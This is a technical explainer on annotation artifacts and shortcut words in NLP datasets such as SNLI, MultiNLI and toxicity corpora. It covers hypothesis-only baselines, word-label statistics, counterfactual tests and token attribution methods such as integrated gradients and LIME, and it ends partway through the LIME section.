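# Finding annotation artifacts and shortcut words in text classifiers with token attribution

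## What is an annotation artifact, and when does it become a shortcut?

Text classification means sorting text into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or online comments into toxic and non-toxic. A program called a classifier usually learns to do this from examples that people have labeled. An annotation artifact is a feature of the text that predicts the label in such a dataset because of how people made it, not because of the task. The artifact becomes a shortcut when a trained classifier relies on it for its predictions. Token attribution methods score each word of an input by its importance to a prediction, and researchers have proposed them for finding shortcuts.

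A classifier reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category, then converts these scores to probabilities. Much of the research on shortcuts has examined BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on unlabeled text, then fine-tuned it by adding a single output layer and training it further on labeled examples of a task.

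The same few cues recur in this work, and Filippova and Ebert (2022) name the best known in their Google Research post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* Classifiers that compare two sentences treat negation words such as "not" and "nobody" as signs of a contradiction. Sentiment classifiers may rely on a rating in a film review, such as "7 out of 10", and ignore the rest. Toxicity detectors react to identity words such as "gay", whatever the rest of the comment means.

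### How workers wrote the inference datasets

Negation became a cue because of how researchers collected data for natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises were existing photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field",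 the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs. They replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses.

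A worker who has to write false sentences quickly will find ways to save effort, and the easiest is to negate something. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. In one of their examples from SNLI, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the contradiction, she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". In the neutral hypothesis, she sells them to help provide for her family. The entailed hypothesis leaves out the details and is only that at least three people are on the dock. Some odder words also mark contradiction, such as "sleeping", because it rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

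The instructions may be partly to blame. Their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, which all later turned up as artifacts, so Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. The workers' habits recur often enough that a simple classifier gets about two thirds of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone. No single word accounts for most of this accuracy, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare, which suggests that workers used many different tricks.

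The labels are mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and 98 percent of those pairs got a majority label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact does not make any single example wrong. It is a fault in the sample as a whole, so checking the examples one at a time will not remove it. Artifacts also occur outside inference data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a study of benchmarks for the truthfulness of language models, cites an earlier finding that in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a claim's wording predicts its label even when the evidence is left out, and negation is the strongest cue.

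### What counts as an artifact

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define an artifact by comparing two distributions. Let D be the distribution of the training examples, and D* the ideal distribution, which represents the task the classifier's makers care about. Let f(x) be 1 if a text x has some feature, such as the word "nobody", and 0 otherwise. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*.

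Nobody has D*. The nearest practical substitute would be a careful sample of the texts the classifier will be used on, labeled by well-trained annotators with expert knowledge. Without such a sample, calling something an artifact requires a judgment about what the task is. For example, a rating in a film review is an excellent guide to the reviewer's opinion, and it counts as an artifact only if we assume the classifier should infer sentiment from the prose. Negation is hard to judge for a different reason. The word "not" does bear on whether two sentences contradict each other, and a fair sample of contradictions might contain more of it than a fair sample of entailments.

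In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define artifacts much more broadly. They argue that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each would have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. "Amazing" fails this test because it appears mostly in positive reviews, in real reviews as well as in badly collected ones. They argue that a competent reader knows the word can appear in sarcasm or under a negation and would not decide on that word alone. Under the definition of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, "amazing" is not an artifact as long as reviewers at large use it in the same way.

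The better definition depends on the purpose. Someone measuring linguistic competence has reason to remove "amazing" as a cue. But the broad definition is close to useless for debugging a sentiment classifier, because nearly every word that a sensible classifier relies on would count as a fault.

### The cue in the data, in the model and in one prediction

People often confuse three questions: whether a cue is present in the data, whether the model uses it in general, and whether it decided a particular prediction. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, while "atheist" was about equally common in both. Counts like these show that a cue is available for a classifier to learn, but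 not whether any classifier has learned it.

To tell whether a model uses an artifact as a shortcut, we have to look at the model's behavior. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" with many identity terms and compared the errors across terms.

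A model that generally relies on a word may not rely on it for every prediction. One of the toxic templates begins "I hate all", and a classifier may well score the finished sentence as toxic because of "hate", whichever identity term follows. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues inverted the rating in film reviews that contained one, 34 percent of the predictions flipped. Their classifier clearly used ratings, but about two thirds of its predictions stayed the same.

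Finding an artifact in a dataset requires different evidence from showing that a model uses it as a shortcut. Word counts and classifiers that see only part of the input can reveal artifacts in the data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, concludes that when such a simple probe succeeds, the benchmark deserves scrutiny, and that the model is a separate question. Editing the cue and checking whether the output changes can test whether the model relies on it. Token attribution explains one prediction at a time, so a claim about the model as a whole requires adding up scores over many inputs.

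### Words and patterns

A lexical artifact consists of particular tokens, such as "nobody" in a hypothesis. An abstract artifact is a pattern in the input that doesn't depend on any particular token. The standard example is word overlap between the premise and hypothesis.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) explain in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* how word overlap misleads. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. The assumption fails for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it.

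Training on MultiNLI does little to correct a model's assumption that word overlap means entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the assumption and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by adding a crude rule about negation and keeping the assumption. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, predicted entailment for most of the pairs that the researchers had built with high overlap but no entailment.

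The distinction matters because token attribution gives each token one number. It can give "nobody" a high score, but it can't score the fact that two sentences share their words. If it highlights all of the shared words, the reader still has to guess why. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI also tend to be longer than entailed ones, and token attribution can't score length either. Partly for this reason, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) restricted their tests to lexical shortcuts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the paper behind the Google post. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

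The tokens in a rating such as "3 out of 10" indicate a bad review only when they appear together. An attribution method would have to highlight the whole phrase for a reader to recognize the cue.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, which they hold back from training. They split the data at random, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution and contain the same artifacts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data of a different kind.

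In their toy example, a small network learns to tell images of stars from images of moons, but in the training images the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes can appear anywhere, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned their positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have passed the original test, so the score couldn't be used to determine which rule the network had learned.

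Collecting more data in the same way does not remove a correlation between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues show this for a word that, in an unbiased source, appears equally often with each of two labels. Suppose that whoever collects the data discards, with probability r, each example that pairs the word with the first label. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the second label is 1/(2 − r), which is one half with no bias (r = 0) and two thirds with r = 0.5. This share does not depend on the number of examples, so the correlation remains however large the training set grows, and it is in the test set too.

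As a partial safeguard, Williams and colleagues kept five of MultiNLI's ten genres out of the training data to test models on unfamiliar material. But workers wrote the hypotheses for those genres under much the same instructions. A classifier that never sees the premise does almost as well on the unfamiliar genres as on the familiar ones, so the change of genre did little to remove the artifacts. A later dataset, ANLI, used a different writing task. As *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes it, annotators were asked to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, which leaves less scope for such cues.

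In the toxicity study, Dixon and colleagues quantified what an ordinary test set misses. They retrained their classifier with 4,620 additional non-toxic texts, chosen to balance the identity terms. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one.

| Classifier | AUC on ordinary held-out comments | AUC on identity templates |
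|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Retrained with balanced identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The biased classifier scored very slightly higher on the ordinary test set, so anyone choosing between the two by that score would have had no reason to pick the other, better classifier.

### Confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unknown one

The templates exposed the problem because the people who wrote them already suspected identity words. A developer who already suspects a cue only needs to confirm it. To do this with an attribution method, the developer can follow the recipe in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which is to collect inputs that contain the suspected cue and compute the scores for the class that the cue should favor. For "nobody", that means collecting hypotheses that contain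 the word and computing scores for contradiction.

Discovering an unknown cue is harder because the developer does not know which inputs to look at. If the cue is missing from the examples she opens, attribution cannot highlight it. If it is there, she still has to recognize the highlighted word as a fault rather than a reasonable basis for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues tested this using X-ray and dog-breed classifiers with deliberately built-in false cues. Attribution picked out a visible cue, such as a hospital tag, when the researchers knew to look for it. It did not reliably reveal the problem when they examined only images without the cue. All of their tasks used images, and a stray word may be easier to notice than a blurred background, so the result is a reason for caution with text classifiers but not direct evidence about them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)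 disputes how general the result is and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

Most evaluations on text are closer to confirming a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one. Filippova and Ebert, for example, present their results as a guide to what to expect "if we believe a lexical shortcut may have been picked".

An annotation artifact can lead a classifier to learn a shortcut. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a system that searches for a small edit that reverses a classifier's prediction. In one warm film review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" made the classifier label the review negative. They suspected that the classifier relied on numerical ratings, so they examined 902 reviews where a very small edit had reversed the prediction. When the system changed a prediction from positive to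 negative, the tokens it removed far more often than their frequency would predict included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

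## What do hypothesis-only classifiers and word counts find without looking inside the model?

Two quick tests for artifacts need only the dataset. The first is to train a new classifier on only part of each example and check whether it can still predict the label. The second is to count how often each word appears with each label.

For inference data, the first test is usually a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on the hypothesis without the premise. A person can't tell whether "A man is asleep" follows from a premise they haven't read, so the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label (the majority class). If it does better, something in the hypotheses predicts the label.

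### Accuracy without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common class. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9 percent for genres seen in training and 52.3 percent for unseen genres, compared with about 35 percent for guessing the most common class. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

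In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. They took InferSent, a neural network that was competitive with the best systems on SNLI, and gave it only the hypotheses. Workers had written the hypotheses in two of the datasets. In five others, people had only labeled pairs that came from rules, automatic matching or edits to existing sentences. The remaining three were conversions of datasets for other language tasks. Six of the datasets show the range of results:

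| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | Workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | Rule-based changes to sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun filled in | 50.0 | 50.0 |

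The hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets, and its gains were largest where workers wrote the hypotheses.

The SPR result is higher than the 80.6 percent that the best earlier system achieved with both sentences, but artifacts explain only part of it. SPR hypotheses attribute a property to something in the premise. A classifier can use general knowledge about experts and campaigns to guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, since such knowledge is part of understanding language. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this knowledge from the habits of annotators.

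Another dataset, FN+, had a grammatical cue that a list of words would not reveal. Its makers replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements produced sentences such as "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses to find out what their classifier had picked up. Among those it had labeled correctly, 44 of the 50 entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 10 of the 50 that were not entailed. The classifier had apparently learned to associate bad grammar with no entailment.

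### Which words give the label away?

To find the words behind the accuracy, Poliak and colleagues computed the probability of a label l given that a hypothesis contains a word w:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In SNLI, the words with high probabilities for entailment included "instrument", "touching" and "least". Those for neutral included "tall", "competition" and "because", and those for contradiction included "sleeping", "Nobody", "alone" and "cat". Three of the top ten contradiction words were forms of "sleep". The lists from Gururangan and colleagues are similar, and also include modifiers such as "sad" and "favorite" as signs of a neutral hypothesis. In MPE, a dataset where the hypothesis-only classifier did not beat the majority-class baseline, the top words mostly had probabilities between 0.5 and 0.67, so none of them strongly predicted a label.

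Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l)) ] = log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent. Gardner and colleagues point out a weakness that is visible in the second form: when all labels are equally common, p(l) is constant, so PMI ranks words by p(l|w) alone and ignores how often they occur. A misspelling that occurs once in the dataset gets the highest possible score. Researchers therefore have to add a somewhat arbitrary correction. Poliak and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, while Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the PMI of rare words toward zero.

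Gardner and colleagues propose a statistic that takes frequency into account. Let p̂ be the observed share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share we would expect if the word carried no information, which is one third in SNLI. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The denominator is how far p̂ would typically differ from p₀ by chance. It shrinks as n grows, so the same difference gives a larger score for a more common word.

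The two scores can disagree about which word is the worse artifact. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak counted words in about 134,000 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93 percent of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84 percent of them in contradictions. For "Nobody", PMI is log₂(0.93 / 0.333) = 1.48 and z is 0.597 / 0.0194, or about 31. The same calculation for "sleeping" gives a lower PMI and a higher z:

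| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (base 2) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" | 592 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 31 |
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 45 |
| A word that occurs once, in a contradiction | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.4 |

PMI better reflects what a classifier could conclude from seeing a word, and "Nobody" predicts contradiction more reliably than "sleeping" does. The z-score measures how strong the evidence is that the share of a word's examples labeled contradiction differs from one third, and it favors words that appear in many examples. "Sleeping" appears in roughly 1,470 of these contradictions and "Nobody" in about 550. Smoothing can also change the order. If we add 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels, the share for "Nobody" falls to 0.73 and the share for "sleeping" only to 0.77, so "sleeping" then ranks first by PMI too.

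A word can have a large z but a small effect. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict significance threshold, a z of about 5, to account for the number of tests. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes if 36 percent of them share a label, which would barely help in guessing the label. The two words with the highest z for the neutral class are "for" and "to". A great many words pass, and whether all of them are faults depends on the disputed claim that no single word should be informative.

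Gardner and colleagues found that models pick up these weaker correlations. They took an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI and gave it inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. Words with a high z for a class raised the predicted probability of that class by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with low-z words. For a RoBERTa model (also related to BERT) trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points. Real inference problems aren't single words, so the experiment shows what the models associate with a word but not how much that association matters in a full sentence.

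Researchers still use such counts on SNLI, and some extend them to word pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis with "nobody is" or "nobody has" was a contradiction. But lists of words and phrases leave out cues such as length, which a hypothesis-only classifier can learn from. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

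### Newer datasets and hypotheses written by language models

Several datasets built after the 2018 results tried to avoid the problem. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on one sentence of each pair for ten inference datasets, old and new, and found that the label still leaked in all of them. The leak was small in a set that people had built by editing existing examples to change their labels, where the hypothesis alone gave 39 percent accuracy against a majority class of 34 percent. It was larger in ANLI, even though its annotators had tried to fool strong models. The hypothesis alone gave 48 percent there, and a model given both sentences reached only 54 percent.

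Hypotheses written by language models contain more clues to the label than those written by people, at least when both get the same instructions. Proebsting and Poliak gave the original SNLI instructions to three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT classifiers trained only on hypotheses reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the model-written datasets, compared with 72 percent on SNLI.

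The cues were also much cruder. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that the people were swimming. "Swimming" occurred 16,281 times in the training hypotheses it wrote, 92 percent of them in contradictions (z of about 159). Mistral often began entailed hypotheses with "There", which occurred 16,707 times, 99 percent of them in entailments. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied "There" from an example in the instructions, much as the wording of the same example seems to have influenced the human workers.

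Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, using only the ten most informative words in each dataset. It exceeded 60 percent accuracy on all three model-written datasets, but on SNLI, where the workers' writing strategies were more varied, it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Checking the labels, the usual test of data quality, would not have revealed these artifacts. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels and 93 percent of SNLI's. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88 percent) than on new ones from SNLI, so GPT-4 had reproduced many of the human writers' habits and followed them more consistently.

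### Artifacts that these tests cannot detect

A hypothesis-only baseline is a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only part of the input. If it succeeds, that part contains information about the label. Its failure is much harder to interpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets that can be solved with a trivial rule but not by any partial-input classifier.

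In one of them they added a code word to each sentence, A, C or E to the premise and B, D or F to the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

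Every row and every column contains each label once. Knowing only that the hypothesis contains B, or only that the premise contains A, therefore leaves all three labels possible. If the nine combinations are equally common, each code word also has a PMI and a z of zero. A model given both sentences can memorize the table and label every example correctly without understanding English.

Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1 percent accuracy. Adding the last noun from the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent. With that noun, the model correctly classified 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two. But in SNLI's captions, children near a camera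 tend to be smiling, and the training set contains several pairs in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis.

An artifact can also be entirely in the part of the input that the baseline ignores. In fact-checking datasets, a system decides whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Researchers have mostly tested the claims for artifacts. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) looked at how dataset makers produce the "insufficient" examples. One easy method is to put a fixed placeholder in the evidence field. They trained a DeBERTa classifier, another model in the BERT family, on such data, and it got a perfect score on the "insufficient" category when the examples used the placeholder. They then gave it 54 examples with relevant but inconclusive evidence, which two annotators had checked.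 It recognized none of them as insufficient and called most of them supported. The claims were the same whichever way the researchers made the evidence, so a claim-only classifier could not have detected the difference.

### Does the full model use the artifacts?

A hypothesis-only baseline, however accurate, is a different model from the one people will use. Gururangan and colleagues tried to connect the two by splitting the test sets into easy examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard examples, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

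The gap is suggestive, but it could have other causes. Examples without giveaway words may simply be more difficult. Gururangan and colleagues also acknowledge that the hard part still contains artifacts. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue against contradiction.

A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had labeled correctly, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" and the premise placed her in a lush green field. Moving her to the Sahara changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.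 A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer contradiction.

The full model, a RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI, usually predicted the label that fit the new premise. It was right on about 73 percent of the 300 edited SNLI examples and did about as well on 300 more from a related task. Its accuracy was above 70 percent for five of the six label changes in SNLI but only 42 percent when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one, so Srikanth and Rudinger are wrong to describe it as consistently above 70 percent. Their main conclusion still holds, since a model that ignored premises could not have got most of the edited examples right. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model might be ignoring the premise but not that it is.

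Rewriting premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing the premise with a random one from the same dataset. An unrelated premise should almost always make the pair neutral, so they took the cases where a model had originally predicted something else and counted how often its answer changed after the swap. They decided against deleting the premise because the model was trained on premise-hypothesis pairs. If its answer stayed the same without a premise, we couldn't tell whether it had been ignoring the premise or was behaving oddly on an unfamiliar kind of input.

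The results depended mostly on the dataset. For models trained on RTE, almost every answer changed. For those trained on MultiNLI, between 47 and 82 percent changed, and the rest stayed the same even though the new premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues also added randomly paired examples, labeled neutral, to one model's MultiNLI training data. The share of answers that changed rose from 72 to almost 100 percent, while the model's accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3 percent. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on the hypothesis, and neither a hypothesis-only baseline nor a table of word counts would distinguish them.

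### Trained and prompted baselines

The original baselines learned from thousands of labeled hypotheses. Some recent studies instead prompt a large language model to predict the label from partial input, without training it on the dataset. The two procedures have similar names but measure different things. A trained classifier can learn that "swimming" predicts contradiction in a particular dataset, while a model that has seen none of the dataset's labels can use that association only if it learned it from other data.

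In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used prompting to check an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules meant to prevent artifacts. Contradictions could not rely on a simple "not", and the hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words. The researchers gave two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models only the hypotheses, with no training on the dataset. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21 and 29 percent. The researchers note that this is below the 33 percent expected from random guessing and conclude that the dataset is robust to simple artifacts.

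A low hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. On a balanced set with three labels, a model that always gave the same answer would get a weighted F1 of about 17 percent, however many artifacts the data contained. A low score may only mean that the models kept choosing one label, which would be reasonable without a premise. The researchers had earlier used a trained word-based classifier to filter out easy pairs, which probably removed some cues, but their own checks indicate that others remain. A rule that guesses the label from the word overlap between premise and hypothesis scored 54 percent on the normal part of the dataset. A rule based on hypothesis length also scored 54 percent on the hard part, though an uneven mix of labels there helped it.

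Qiu and colleagues found direct evidence that models acquire such shortcuts from a dataset's examples. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, handled inconclusive evidence well when they only prompted it, but failed in the same way as DeBERTa after they trained it on the placeholder data. A few examples in the prompt may also have some effect. When Elazar and colleagues swapped the MultiNLI premises, GPT-3 changed 93 percent of its answers with no examples in the prompt, but only 62 percent with three sets of labeled examples.

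When a prompted model answers test items without seeing the question, its success is more informative than its failure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, has three large language models answer each item from the choices alone and takes a majority vote. If they get an item right, it may well contain a clue, although they might also have guessed from general knowledge. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a clue, because a model trained on similar items might find one that they missed.

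*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) makes this argument about tests that combine images and text. Designers usually check these tests by hiding the image and seeing whether an existing model can still answer. The paper recommends training a separate classifier on the text of the test set. The designer splits the test set into several parts, trains on all but one, predicts the answers in the remaining part and repeats this for each part. The result measures what a model could learn from regularities in the test set, and each question gets a score, so the designer knows which ones to examine.

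A trained classifier can still be a weak baseline. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a small neural network, on SNLI hypotheses and used it to reduce the weight of artifact-heavy examples when training a full model. The paper gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7 percent in the text and 45.8 percent in the results table. Both are well below the 67 percent that fastText reached on the same dataset in 2018 by counting words and word pairs. A partial-input baseline's accuracy is only a lower limit on how well the visible part of the input can predict the label, so a poorly trained classifier can make a dataset seem to have fewer artifacts than it does.

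## How do gradients, integrated gradients and LIME score the words of an input?

Unlike word counts and hypothesis-only baselines, token attribution needs the trained classifier. Attribution methods define a token's importance in different ways and can give opposite answers. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to one film review and one BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not have told from these scores whether she was right.

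A neural classifier turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers learned during training. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let f(x) be the logit of the class we want to explain.

### Gradients

For each of the d numbers in a token's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly and the rest of the input stays the same. One backward pass computes these rates for every token, so the method needs little compute.

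To rank the tokens, we have to reduce each list of slopes to one number. A common choice is the L2 norm, which is the length of the list treated as a vector:

score(i) = √( Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢⱼ)² )

A high score means that a small change to the token's embedding could change the logit a lot. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the class.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

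score(i) = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ

A token's gradient-times-input score estimates how much the class's logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same as it shrank. A positive score means the token counts for the class, and a negative score means it counts against it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple case where that assumption fails. A function of one input x rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both scores are 0, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a classifier is already confident, further evidence can barely change its output, so the gradient may be close to zero even for the words that made it confident.

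### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method compares the input with a baseline b, an input that should carry no information, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

score(i) = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

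Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral. Users can check this for themselves, because the exact scores have a property called completeness. They add up to the difference between the logit of the input and the logit of the baseline:

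Σᵢ score(i) = f(x) − f(b)

If the scores don't add up, the user needs more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero text, even though no one could type one in, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Zero is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a word that doesn't matter. They tried integrated gradients on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the name "charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of the questions in the training data.

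Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to give interchangeable inputs equal scores. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of conditions. Methods that meet reasonable conditions can still give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller of the two along the whole path. Shapley values, the basis of a method described below, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

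### LIME, SHAP and attention weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the input, removes random words from each and records the classifier's output. A mask z describes each copy, with a 1 for every word that remains and a 0 for every word that is gone. LIME then fits a linear model, g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, by choosing the weights that minimize

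Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original text, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Copies that are missing only a few words count more. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words and fits weights only for those.

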